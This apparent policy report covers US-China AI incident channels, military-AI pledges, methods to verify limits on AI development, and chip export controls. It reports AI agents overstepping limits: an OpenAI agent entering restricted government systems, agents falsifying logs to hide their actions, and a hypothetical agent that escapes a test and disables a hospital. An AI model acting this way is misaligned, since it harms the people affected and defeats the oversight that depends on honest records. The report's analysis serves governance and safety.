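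China's commerce ministry places the dialogue under the two countries' trade talks, in a statement carried by Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. This gives the dialogue a senior American sponsor in Bessent, who favours modest, voluntary safeguards and has shaped Trump's policy in that direction. But it exposes the dialogue to trade disputes. When Bessent and He spoke on 6 November, the Chinese side expressed "serious concern" about recent American restrictions, according to Xinhua's *Chinese vice premier holds video call with U.S. treasury secretary, trade representative* (2026).

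China's foreign ministry said in September that the two sides would sign a separate memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. In the first hour of a cyberattack, though, the victim may not know whether a company or an army is behind it, or therefore which channel to use.

### What the two sides agreed in Shenzhen

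Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, during an Asia-Pacific leaders' summit in Shenzhen. The next day Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders wanted a human role in "any military decisions that SI makes" and had ruled out letting it act alone in "major military actions". AsiaOne reported the interview in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

Those two phrases describe different promises. Many warships carry guns that can track and shoot down incoming missiles without an order, because a sailor would react too slowly. A rule about *any* military decision would forbid this, but a rule about *major* actions probably would not. Bessent later repeated the narrower version, saying that no major operation should begin without human involvement. A general who approves an air campaign satisfies that rule even if software then picks thousands of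 targets and officers approve each one in seconds. China's state security minister, Chen Yixin, wrote in September that AI had already moved into a key role in combat, and cited AI-directed strikes in the American and Israeli war with Iran.

The Chinese account is vaguer. Xinhua reported that Xi told Trump the two countries should prevent security risks from AI and "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). This is a statement by Xi rather than an agreement between the two men, and it doesn't mention the military. Xi had used almost the same words at the White House in September. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports that the Chinese summary also promised more cooperation on AI in general and an action plan for the wider relationship. The American government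 had not yet published its own summary when Bessent spoke.

The two accounts don't contradict each other, and Xi may well have agreed to what Bessent described. But if an American official accused China of breaking the understanding, Beijing could say it had never published such a promise. More than a week after the meeting, neither side had explained how the understanding would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

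It is also unclear whether the promised November dialogue took place. On 10 November Bessent said the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue, and that he expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). A week later the dialogue still had no separate date, and China's public summary didn't mention testing, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). By the end of the month neither government appeared to have announced a session or said that the channel was working. They may count the leaders' conversation as the promised exchange, in which case they met the deadline without the technical experts that MacCarthy and Schonander thought essential.

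### What a working channel needs

Setting up a secure line between Washington and Beijing is easier than getting companies to report the incidents it would be used for. Before the US government can warn China about an American company's AI agent, the company has to notice what the agent did and tell the government. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, that both countries would first need to make their major AI companies report serious incidents.

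Existing rules don't do this well. A 2025 California law gives frontier AI developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency office, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. China requires operators of critical computer systems to report serious cyber incidents within an hour. This rule helps when the victim is Chinese, but it doesn't require a Chinese AI developer to report what its agent did to a computer abroad.

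The two governments also need to agree on how serious an incident must be before one has to call the other. Triolo thinks a likely trigger would be any autonomous agent that gains unauthorised access to computers in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, expects a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. Chan's threshold would exclude most of the known incidents of 2026. In June, for instance, one of OpenAI's agents got into restricted parts of an Australian government site for health statistics, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached any individual patient's records.

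With a low threshold, staff who exchange a few minor alerts a month learn whom to call and what a normal message looks like, whereas a channel reserved for disasters may get its first real use during one. But alerts are embarrassing because a government has to admit to its rival that one of its country's companies has lost control of something, so both governments would be tempted to decide that an event fell just short of the threshold. As a compromise, they could report routine incidents to technical staff in a weekly message and call immediately only about harm that is continuing or could look like an attack. Melanie Sisson, also at Brookings, adds that anything touching nuclear command systems should quickly reach both countries' leaders.

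A hotline is useful only if someone answers it. Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies told the Los Angeles Times before the summit that a hotline's usefulness would depend on who staffed it and how much each government cared about it. The two countries' record is poor. When an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the Pentagon asked for a call between defence ministers, and Beijing declined. A channel would work better if named technical staff were on duty at all hours and could reply without first getting a minister's approval. *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks* (Al-Sayed, 2026) discusses as a model the nuclear centres that Washington and Moscow set up in 1987, which are open around the clock.

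Both sides also need rules for handling sensitive information. Triolo thinks the channel's survival depends on how well they protect it. If American officials used a Chinese alert to attack the system it described, or leaked the alert to embarrass Beijing, China would probably not send another. Each side could promise to use alerts only to stop the incident and not to publish them without permission. Neither could check whether the other's intelligence agencies complied, so officials would have to assume that those agencies might see anything they sent.

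### An agent in a hospital

Suppose an American company is testing an unreleased agent on a hacking exercise. The agent escapes the test, uses a stolen password to enter the network of a hospital in China and, while looking for more computing power, shuts down the system that stores scans. The hospital postpones surgeries and diverts ambulances. Chinese investigators trace the traffic to a data centre in Virginia, but they can't tell from the traffic alone whether the intrusion was an accident or an American operation.

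To settle that question and stop the agent, the two governments would have to exchange roughly this:

| | The United States, for the company | China, for the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Within the first hours | An American company's agent did it, nobody ordered it, and whether it is still running | Which systems have failed, since when, and whether patients are in danger |
| To stop the agent | The accounts, addresses and passwords it used, what it changed, and every other Chinese system it entered | Logs from the hospital's servers, so that the company can find every copy |
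| Afterwards | What task the agent had and why its safeguards failed | How the hospital recovered and what remains damaged |
| Need not disclose | Model weights, architecture and training methods | Patient records and the layout of unrelated networks |

Either government might make the first call. In July, Hugging Face noticed the intrusion into its systems before OpenAI said its agents were responsible. VOA reported that OpenAI's agents falsified logs to try to hide what they were doing, so the hospital's logs may also be more reliable than the company's.

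Both sides would find this exchange uncomfortable. Details of which systems the agent entered and how it got in would show Beijing what an unreleased American model can do. China would have to admit that one stolen password was enough to cripple a hospital, and hand over server logs that American intelligence agencies would want.

The uncomfortable details would also make the American message believable. Suppose Chinese officials start by thinking there is a 30% chance that the attack was deliberate. A simple denial shouldn't change their estimate, because Washington would deny it in either case. A full list of compromised systems would be stronger evidence of an accident, because sending it after a deliberate attack would mean giving up access that American hackers had worked for. Suppose Washington would send such a list after 80% of accidents but only 10% of deliberate attacks. If the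 list arrives, the chance that the attack was deliberate falls to 0.03/(0.03 + 0.56), or about 5%. If no list arrives, the chance rises to 0.27/(0.27 + 0.14), or about 66%.

A channel can make things worse if Chinese officials expect it to work and it doesn't. Silence could be innocent if the company has not noticed the break-in or has not told Washington. The public, for example, learned of Google's break-ins only after four months. If poor reporting meant that Washington could send a full list after only 20% of accidents, silence would be weak evidence, and the estimate would stay near 33%. But the channel would then fail to provide its intended reassurance after the other 80% of accidents.

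Incidents involving Chinese models can be hard to trace because many of the best ones have weights that anyone can download. If one of these models broke into an Ohio hospital's computer network, the person running it might be in Brazil, and neither the Chinese developer nor the Chinese government would have any record of it. Beijing could truthfully say it knew nothing about the incident, but American officials would have no particular reason to believe it.

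Even a perfect channel between Washington and Beijing would leave out every other country. An AI incident could hit a hospital in Australia or India, and neither power has promised to warn anyone but the other. Chinese officials say they want the United Nations to have a central role in governing AI, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. The same report lists topics Bessent thought the dialogue might cover, including the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups. Progress on that would also help other countries, though they would have no say in how the two powers pursued it.

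### The wider pledges on military AI

More countries have signed up to rules for military AI, but the United States and China have not both accepted the same detailed text. The American government published its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023 and revised it that November. States that endorse it say they will review AI weapons for legality, test them throughout their life cycles, have senior officials oversee the most consequential uses and be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The declaration bans no weapons, is not legally binding and has no inspectors. The first version included the 2022 promise about nuclear weapons, but the revised one dropped it.

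By late 2024, 58 states had endorsed the declaration, including Britain, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea, but China, Russia and India had not. Most of the endorsers were American allies or partners that already followed similar rules or had no advanced military AI, so their signatures probably changed less than one might expect from their number.

The Netherlands and South Korea started a separate series of summits on responsible AI in the military domain, known as REAIM. At the first, in The Hague in 2023, both the United States and China supported a general call to action. In Seoul the following year, about 60 countries endorsed a more detailed "blueprint", but China did not. At the third, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed a list of 20 principles. The signatories included Britain, France, Germany, Canada, South Korea and Ukraine. The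 United States and China did not sign.

The A Coruña principles affirmed human responsibility for AI weapons and called for clear chains of command, thorough testing and some sharing of information about national oversight. These are close to what Bessent described nine months later. The two governments may find it easier to accept a sentence from each other than a document written by 35 other countries, especially when they are free to decide what the sentence means.

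That freedom is a weakness if each side later accuses the other of cheating. In proposals published in September, Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai asked for a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that the two countries could not use the same words to justify different levels of autonomy. He also asked for explicit bans on AI that decides by itself to use nuclear weapons or to attack nuclear command systems. Sisson, writing alongside him, argued that only humans should be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or important infrastructure. Neither government has endorsed these proposals. The rules on cyberattacks would be somewhat easier to check than a promise about how a general reaches decisions, because an attack by an autonomous agent would leave traces on the victim's computers.

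### Confidence-building, or all that rivalry allows

Trump was open about wanting little from the September summit. Before meeting Xi, he wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is". Afterwards he told reporters that the United States was at least a year ahead and "not going to be putting on brakes". He said of sharing technology with China, "I'm not looking to open it up."

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official who now studies China and technology at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks September's limited results may be close to the most the two countries can agree on. The United States is ahead, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, so neither wants to accept limits. He also thinks talks can help both governments understand the dangers and build some confidence. These views are compatible, because governments that don't trust each other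 can still agree to warn each other of danger, and after a few honest warnings they may agree to something more.

Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization in Beijing sees the working-level and military talks as an effort to make stability depend less on the two presidents' friendship. Zhu Feng of Nanjing University called the Shenzhen meeting the friendliest of the year, but warned against "excessive illusions" because the United States had not changed its basic choice to compete. The week's events fit Zhu's view better, since the American government had tightened its chip restrictions three days before the presidents met and China's commerce ministry had threatened to respond.

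The two countries could still have a working incident channel despite their rivalry. Washington can tell Beijing which hospital computers an agent has entered without handing over a model or slowing its training. Bessent also hoped to compare tests of unreleased models. Trump's refusal to "open it up" is a bigger obstacle there, because useful results would reveal how capable those models are. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University suggests starting with something easier, a conversation about how each country sees the risks and what it can do about them at home.

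So far the two governments have described a channel, but neither has publicly reported sending a message through it. The channel will build confidence only if they use it. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. They could name the offices that will answer messages and have them exchange a test alert or a report on an incident that a company has already made public. Neither step would require a concession on chips.

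## Checking limits on AI development between states

The understandings the United States and China reached in 2026 do not limit what either country may build. If they ever agree on a limit, each will want evidence that the other is keeping to it. Two technical reports describe how they could get that evidence. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, estimate which methods would work against a determined government and how long the others would take to develop. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper, describe six layers of checks, each of which could in principle detect a breach on its own.

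How much there is to check depends on the agreement. Amodei's September essay proposed four possible agreements with China, each more ambitious than the last, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*:

1. A ban on using AI to help make biological weapons.
2. Tests of powerful models before release, for hacking, biological and alignment risks.
3. A "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement.
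4. A full pause, which he thinks unlikely because it would be so hard to verify.

Amodei argued that if the United States widened its lead over the next three to five years, both sides would have more room to negotiate limits. That would also leave time to develop better checks. But he feared that dangerous agents could arrive within 6 to 12 months, and an agreement made that soon would have to rely on checks that already work.

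### A ban on AI-assisted biological weapons

A government can check part of this ban today. Its experts can ask another country's public models for help with a pathogen and see whether they refuse. The experts learn less from testing a model whose weights anyone can download, because a user may be able to remove its safeguards.

Nobody can test a model that a military laboratory uses in private, and the laboratory would not need many chips. The methods in Baker and colleagues' paper are designed for projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months, so most of them would miss it. The three layers that rely on people would still apply:

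- **Whistleblower programmes** give employees a confidential way to report a breach to the other side or to an international body. Baker and colleagues want the programmes to cover only breaches of the agreement, so that staff don't reveal unrelated secrets. They also discuss how to protect whistleblowers from their own government, which may be the one breaking the rules. An offer of asylum abroad might do more than a domestic law.
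- **Interviews** let inspectors question employees separately and look for inconsistencies.
- **National intelligence** includes spies, intercepted messages and hacking. A government can use it without the other side's consent, but may be unable to show its evidence to anyone else.

All three could start now. Scher and Thiergart expect interviews and whistleblower programmes to be effective. Baker and colleagues say their effectiveness is unclear because it depends on how many people know about a breach and how loyal those people are. The Soviet biological weapons programme supports the more cautious view, since no major defector emerged for 17 years.

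The ban may hold anyway, because neither government wants terrorists to get help with a pathogen. A government that wants biological weapons for itself would be much harder to catch.

### Tests before release

Each government could test its own country's models and send the other the results, much as Bessent hoped to do after Shenzhen. This could begin at once, but each side would have to trust the other's testers.

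If the United States wanted to test a Chinese model itself, American testers would need to know that they had the right model and not a less dangerous version. The Chinese developer would need to know that the testers couldn't copy the model. The tests would also have to measure the danger properly.

For the first two, Scher and Thiergart propose a trusted execution environment, a sealed area of a chip in which only approved code can run. Both sides would first inspect and approve the test program. The developer would then load its model into the sealed area, and the chip would record a digital fingerprint of the weights. The test would output only the scores, and neither side would see the other's data. After release, inspectors could check that the model serving customers had the same fingerprint.

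Nvidia already sells chips with a feature of this kind. Scher and Thiergart expected simple versions of the test to be possible soon, but warned that existing chips may not be secure enough against a well-resourced state. Better chips would not solve the third problem. As Baker and colleagues point out, even if inspectors can prove that a model scored below some limit on a test, someone still has to show that such a score means the model is safe.

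A rule about release also does not cover any model that a company keeps to itself. Anthropic had its first Mythos-class models for about four months before it released one widely. A developer that used an unreleased model only to build the next one would not have to test it, although this is the use a speed limit is meant to control.

### What a cap on training runs would take

Most published methods were designed for a cap on the computing used in any one training run, which is a simpler rule than a speed limit. Checking such a cap would involve roughly four steps.

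1. **Find the chips.** Inspectors visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure that none leave. Scher and Thiergart say this could start immediately if governments let the inspectors in. Later chips might report their own location by answering signals from servers around the world. A signal can't travel faster than light, so a chip that replies within two milliseconds is at most 300 km away.
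2. **Set aside sites that are too small.** This is becoming harder, because companies can spread a training run over several sites. Scher and Thiergart think inspectors may have to watch groups of as few as 5,000 chips.
3. **Check the records.** Each data centre keeps a log of its jobs. Inspectors pick some, repeat parts of them on other computers and see whether the results match.
4. **Compare the records with physical measurements.** Power meters show roughly how hard the chips are working, and network taps, which copy the data passing between chips, show whether it fits the job in the log.

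Inspectors would then add up the chip-hours they could not account for. A data centre with 50,000 chips can run for 108 million chip-hours in 90 days. Suppose a forbidden training run needs 20 million. If inspectors have verified 95% of the centre's activity, only 5.4 million chip-hours are unaccounted for, so the run can't have happened there. At 80%, the gap is 21.6 million, which is enough for the run. Ten such centres verified at 95% would leave 54 million, enough for a run split among them, so inspectors would need either better records or evidence that the centres didn't work together.

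The methods differ a lot in how soon they could be ready:

| Method | What it can show | When it could work |
|---|---|---|
| Counting chips, with cameras | Where the declared chips are | Now, if inspectors get in |
| Interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence | Anything that staff know | Now, with uncertain reliability |
| Limiting the data that flows in and out of small groups of chips | That these chips can't usefully join a large training run | Probably soon, with minor changes to existing technology |
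| A secure processor beside each chip | Whether the chip is doing the declared work | One version within two years, by a 2024 estimate |
| Power meters and network taps | Whether activity fits the records | After more research, possibly on existing chips |
| Repeating parts of recorded jobs | Whether the records are true | After both sides have a computing site that they trust |
| Security features inside chips | A detailed log of each chip's work | Simple versions now, but strong ones may require new chips |

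Scher and Thiergart judged that the vast majority of the methods they reviewed would need years of research. Their most specific estimate was for the secure processor, which could sit in a case that destroys the chip if someone tampers with it. They thought engineers could design and test one version in less than two years, a period that has now passed, and then add it to existing chips. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026), an August commentary, does not dispute the sceptics' view that checks that protect secrets are still not robust enough against a government.

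### Why a speed limit is harder to check

A cap on training limits a quantity that inspectors can add up, if imperfectly, but nobody has a comparable unit for a limit on recursive self-improvement. Nathan Lambert, who writes about AI models, argues in ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* that nobody can even measure where the frontier is. Aditya Sinha similarly objects in The New Indian Express that the limit requires "a speedometer nobody has built".

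METR made the best attempt so far, estimating that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled but that the true figure could be 1.3 or 3 times. If a treaty had set the limit at 1.5, METR could not have said with confidence whether Anthropic was above it. Foreign inspectors at a reluctant company would probably know less than METR did.

Deciding what the limit should cover is also hard. In Amodei's second essay, self-improvement ranges from using a model to write code that filters data, which companies have done for years, to models that build their successors with no human involvement. Any line between these is partly arbitrary. A company can also speed up without using more chips if its models find better training methods, and its compute records would not show the change.

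Negotiators could instead limit something that contributes to self-improvement. Sinha notes that Amodei himself concedes that limits on inputs may be "gameable". There are two main candidates:

- **A waiting period.** Under the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants in American law, inspectors would need two dates for each model: when it finished training and when researchers first used it to improve other models. Both dates should be in the company's own logs, but neither is visible from outside.
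- **A cap on compute for AI research.** Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project prefers this. Inspectors could count chip-hours as they would for a cap on training, but they would have to separate research from ordinary business. A model that fixes a customer's code and one that fixes a researcher's code put much the same load on a chip.

In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) projects that a 60- to 90-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. These are medians with wide uncertainty, and they assume that the waiting rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. Even a perfectly verified wait might therefore delay automation by only a few months.

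A commentary in AI Frontiers proposes a more direct approach, which it calls whole-lab inspection. American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's leading AI companies, with access to the buildings and permission to read internal messages, work logs, code and records of computer use. They would start with the largest computing jobs and ask whether each was meant to make models more capable. They could also limit how long AI agents work without supervision and forbid them to start training runs by themselves. The commentary argues that this needs no new technology, since most AI companies already record their employees' screens and keystrokes.

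This is probably the only way to check a limit on the speed of AI development in the near future, but it would take far more people than the six evaluators METR has at Anthropic. AI agents could read the logs for the inspectors if both governments trusted the agents.

Scher and Thiergart also consider building AI systems that refuse to violate international agreements. They thought this was probably feasible for 2024 systems after a few years of work, but might be extremely difficult for more capable ones. It would also require developers to have largely solved the alignment problem, which a speed limit is supposed to give them time to work on.

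### A full pause

In one respect a full pause is easier to check than a speed limit. If all large training runs are forbidden, inspectors at a known data centre don't have to judge why a run is taking place or how much it will speed up research. They could also make the site unsuitable for training. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of 128 chips with fast connections inside each group but only a slow connection to everything else. The slow connection is enough for answering users' questions in text, but not for training a large model efficiently across groups. Inspectors would need access to the building but not to any code.

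This would fit a pause that keeps existing services running, such as the one Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Under their draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition that limits the scale of training and restricts dangerous research.

The hard part is finding undeclared chips. AI Frontiers suggests comparing chipmakers' production and sales records with what inspectors find, then looking at satellite images and electricity use. Few companies make advanced chips, so their records should be fairly complete, but even small errors matter. If the world had ten million advanced chips and inspectors lost track of 1%, the missing 100,000 would be enough for 20 sites of 5,000 chips each.

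A given number of missing chips becomes more dangerous as a pause goes on, because researchers find ways to train the same model with less computing. If the amount needed halved every year, after two years 100,000 chips could do the work that once took 400,000. Research into better methods may need few chips, so inspectors would depend on interviews and whistleblowers to detect it. Inspectors could start counting known chips at once, but they would need longer to become confident that none are hidden, especially among chips that have already changed hands.

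These problems support Amodei's doubts about a pause, but they also apply to a speed limit, because a government could use a hidden data centre to evade either. His third agreement may therefore be harder to verify than his fourth, even though it requires less.

### Openness and secrecy

Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that rivals seldom accept inspection because what inspectors see may also help their government attack, for example by showing where the weapons are. Two governments in an arms race could both save money by agreeing to build fewer weapons, but each would need to see enough of the other's forces to know that it was complying. An agreement is possible only if the inspected state can safely allow that much access, and often it can't. One of their cases is Iraq after the Gulf War of 1991, where inspections thorough enough to settle doubts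 about its weapons could also have exposed the government to attack.

Their argument applies only weakly to counting chips. Large data centres are already visible from space, and the number of chips inside reveals a country's capacity but not how its models work. The argument applies much more strongly when inspectors check what the chips are doing. Unlike counting missiles, this kind of inspection could let an inspector copy a model's weights and so obtain the model itself. Some data centres also do work for armed forces and intelligence agencies, which would be even less willing to show their records to a rival.

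AI Frontiers replies that inspection would do little extra harm, because governments can already steal AI companies' secrets through hacking, bribery or staff who change jobs. This is partly true, but permission to read everything would reveal more than stealing some secrets. The companies clearly think they still have something to protect, since Anthropic withholds its model architecture even from METR. The country that is ahead would also have more to lose. If the agreement later collapsed, the other side would resume the race with what it had learned.

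Baker and colleagues want technology to reduce the conflict between inspection and secrecy. A network tap that both governments had examined could study the traffic inside a data centre and report only whether it matched the declared work, so inspectors would not need to see the model. Both sides would have to trust the device, however, and how to establish that trust is one of the problems researchers have not solved. A processor that can disconnect chips could also let whoever controls it shut down another country's data centre, so Baker and colleagues suggest that several parties should have to approve any such action.

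Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, would remove much of the secrecy instead. His plan for an agreement between the United States and China, outlined in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, would make public what frontier training data centres do, including model architectures and training methods. Data centres that serve customers would stay private. Inspectors would have fewer secrets to steal, and outside researchers could look for dangerous practices. But the leading companies would have to give away methods they spent billions of dollars developing, and countries outside the agreement could use them too.

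For now, governments that want to check more than the number of chips must either let a rival see their companies' secrets or wait for devices that may take years to develop.

### Combining imperfect checks

No single check needs to be very good if governments use several. Suppose each of three independent checks has a 30% chance of catching a breach in a given year. The chance that all three miss it is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34%, so the chance that at least one catches it is about 66%.

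In practice, checks are rarely independent. Suppose three checks work only at declared data centres, where each catches half of the breaches, and 40% of all breaches would happen elsewhere. Each check then catches 30% of all breaches. Together, the three catch 87.5% of breaches at declared sites and none elsewhere, so they catch 60% of 87.5%, or about 53%, overall. Adding more checks of this kind can't raise the total above 60%.

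Several checks can fail for the same reason. Power meters and network taps may share a design flaw. A government that can frighten employees out of reporting a breach can probably also make them lie in interviews. Baker and colleagues call their six layers of checks only "largely independent".

Every extra check can also raise a false alarm. In the earlier model of a repeated race, with the same payoffs and a weight of 0.7 on the next year, restraint requires a detection rate of 43% plus two points for each point of false alarms. If each check has an independent 2% chance of a false alarm per year, and any alarm ends the agreement, the combinations compare as follows:

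| Checks | Breaches caught | False alarms per year | Detection needed | Does restraint hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 30% | 2% | 47% | No |
| Three, fully independent | 66% | 6% | 55% | Yes |
| Three, at declared sites only | 53% | 6% | 55% | No |
| Four, at declared sites only | 56% | 8% | 58% | No |
| Three at declared sites and a whistleblower programme | 67% | 8% | 58% | Yes |

The whistleblower programme in the last row catches only 30% of breaches, but that rate applies wherever they happen. The programme therefore improves detection much more than a fourth device would at sites that inspectors already watch.

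Governments could reduce false alarms by waiting until two checks raise an alarm before they respond. With three independent checks, this would cut false alarms to about 0.1% a year, but it would also cut detection to 22%. They would do better to treat the first alarm as a reason for a closer inspection, as long as the agreement obliges the other side to allow one.

All these figures are for a full year. If the chance of discovery is spread evenly over time, three independent checks catch only about 41% of breaches within six months. That may be too slow if a developer can gain a decisive lead in that time.

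## Chip export controls as leverage over outsiders

A government with enough power over suppliers can restrict exports to a rival without the rival's permission, which it would need to inspect the rival's data centres. The United States has been able to hold back Chinese AI development this way since October 2022, when it introduced controls on advanced AI chips and chipmaking machines. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes these controls as sweeping, unilateral and extraterritorial. The United States has since also used access to chips to change what companies in allied and neutral countries do.

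### A supply chain with few alternatives

TSMC manufactures nearly all the best AI chips, including those that compete with Nvidia's, and ASML is the only company that makes extreme ultraviolet machines, which print the finest patterns on silicon. A chipmaker without these machines can print fine patterns in several passes on older ones, but it spends more money and gets fewer working chips.

Neither TSMC nor ASML is American. Washington reaches such companies through the foreign direct product rule, which applies American export law to some goods that never enter the United States. Roughly, a foreign-made chip needs an American licence if it meets two conditions:

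- Its maker used certain American technology or software, or made the chip in a plant whose equipment came from such technology.
- It is going to a country or company that the rule covers.

Almost every advanced chip plant uses American machines, so nearly every advanced chip meets the first condition. A manufacturer that ignores the rule risks being fined and losing the American tools it needs to operate. In 2020 the Commerce Department applied a version of the rule to Huawei, the Chinese electronics company. TSMC stopped supplying Huawei that September, although Huawei was its second-largest customer.

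The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has widened the rule several times since. BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) extended it to more chipmaking equipment but exempted equipment shipped from the Netherlands and Japan, which by then had their own controls.

### The Netherlands and Japan

Under the export controls of October 2022, American toolmakers such as Applied Materials lost Chinese customers, while the Dutch company ASML and the Japanese company Tokyo Electron could go on selling to them. American officials pressed the Dutch and Japanese governments to close this gap, and the three governments reached an unpublished understanding in January 2023.

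The United States offered the Netherlands and Japan little except that companies in all three countries would face similar limits. Its threat was mostly unspoken. It could have tried to restrict ASML's most advanced machines directly, because they contain a light source from San Diego. The Netherlands and Japan also rely on American military protection.

Japan began requiring export licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment in July 2023. The Netherlands followed in September, requiring licences for the better models in ASML's older line of deep ultraviolet machines. ASML had never shipped its newer extreme ultraviolet machines to China, because the Dutch government had withheld permission since 2019. Chinese chipmakers used the months of warning to stock up, and in the third quarter of 2023 they bought 46% of the machines ASML sold, by value. Days after the Dutch government published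 its rule, China announced that it would require licences to export gallium and germanium, two metals that chipmakers need.

The Match Act, a bill now before Congress, would write an unspoken American threat to allies into law. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the administration would first negotiate with allies about tighter limits on chipmaking tools, then impose the limits on foreign companies anyway. An earlier draft would have stopped ASML's staff from maintaining restricted machines already in China. The current draft would allow this with American permission. ASML expects about 20% of its revenue this year to come from China, so the Dutch government has a strong reason to bargain over the details.

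### G42's choice

G42, an AI developer in Abu Dhabi chaired by the Emirati national security adviser, had more to gain. In 2023 it wanted Nvidia's best chips, which required American licences, but it also used Huawei equipment and owned stakes in Chinese technology companies. Officials in Washington feared that the technology would pass to China, and in January 2024 the chairman of a House committee asked the Commerce Department to consider blacklisting G42.

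G42 said it was removing its Chinese hardware, and its investment fund sold its Chinese holdings. In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 and took a seat on its board. The two companies also gave the American and Emirati governments assurances about security. Large chip deliveries took longer. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved sales to G42 equivalent to up to 35,000 of Nvidia's then-newest chips.

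This is the clearest case of leverage changing an outsider's conduct. The demand was specific, and G42 could meet it without great loss. G42 also faced a penalty for refusing and a reward for agreeing, and Microsoft had people close enough to notice if Huawei equipment came back. But the bargain was about whose technology G42 used, and did nothing to slow AI development. It probably sped development up a little, because it brought large numbers of advanced chips to a country that had few.

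### Pax Silica

In December 2025 the State Department launched Pax Silica, a group of countries based on the same idea. Members promise to cooperate on the whole AI supply chain, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres, and to depend less on unreliable suppliers. Its declaration is not binding and doesn't name China. Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Britain, Israel and Australia signed at or soon after the launch, and Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and India joined in early 2026.

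Pax Silica offers members closer access to American technology and investment, and implies that outsiders will get lower priority. It is hard to identify anything a member has changed because of this offer. Several members already had export controls, and G42 had sided with the United States before the group existed. Membership also guarantees less than it seems to, because the declaration gave members no right to keep using two models that the Commerce Department made Anthropic withdraw in June 2026. Jacob Helberg, the official who designed Pax Silica, said the curbs on foreign access were meant to keep infrastructure safe, according to The Star's *Anthropic, China and why Pax Silica architect thinks the US can keep* (2026).

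In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei proposes a stricter version. Democracies would share chips and chipmaking machines freely among themselves and deny them to adversaries. They would also coordinate testing for dangerous capabilities, and countries that met the coalition's standards could join later. Unlike Pax Silica, this plan ties access to safety rules. But members would also have to reject AI-powered repression, a condition that China's government is unlikely to accept, whatever it is offered in return.

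### Chips for China, offered and withdrawn

The United States has both tightened and loosened its chip controls on China. In December 2025, after months of lobbying by Nvidia's Jensen Huang, Trump agreed to let the company sell its H200 chip, one generation behind its best, to approved Chinese customers. In return, the US government asked for a quarter of the revenue but no commitments about how China develops AI.

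The rule that followed in January 2026 set several conditions, listed in the Federal Register. Shipments of a chip to China and Macau could not exceed half of what its maker shipped to US customers, and buyers had to screen out unauthorised remote users. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by 11 May the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, but none had shipped. One reason was China's reluctance to buy them. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* says Beijing avoided the H200 to develop its own industry. Nvidia has since stopped selling the H200 in China.

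On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department went after rented computing. Its new rule, which CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access to AI* describes as temporary, deals with Chinese developers that use American chips in other countries' data centres. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) gives the main terms:

- A supplier needs a licence to send chips to any data centre that will give a company with headquarters in China, or in about 20 other countries, more computing power than roughly 750 H100s, the Nvidia chip that preceded the H200. Systems that recommend products or posts are exempt.
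- Shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil need licences too, except for American companies that meet reporting requirements.
- Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence.
- Countries that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions.

The last term gives leverage over governments as well as companies. Malaysia had announced the week before that its data centres would have to disclose their chip imports and power use.

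A week later the department blacklisted Megaspeed, a Singapore-based Nvidia customer that it suspected of supplying restricted chips to China, along with six other companies in Southeast Asia. By then the case had become a political scandal. Huang had admitted to an affair with a former Megaspeed executive whom American officials suspected of working for Chinese intelligence. He resigned on 12 November, and Nvidia's board reinstated him 11 days later, after Trump lobbied the directors.

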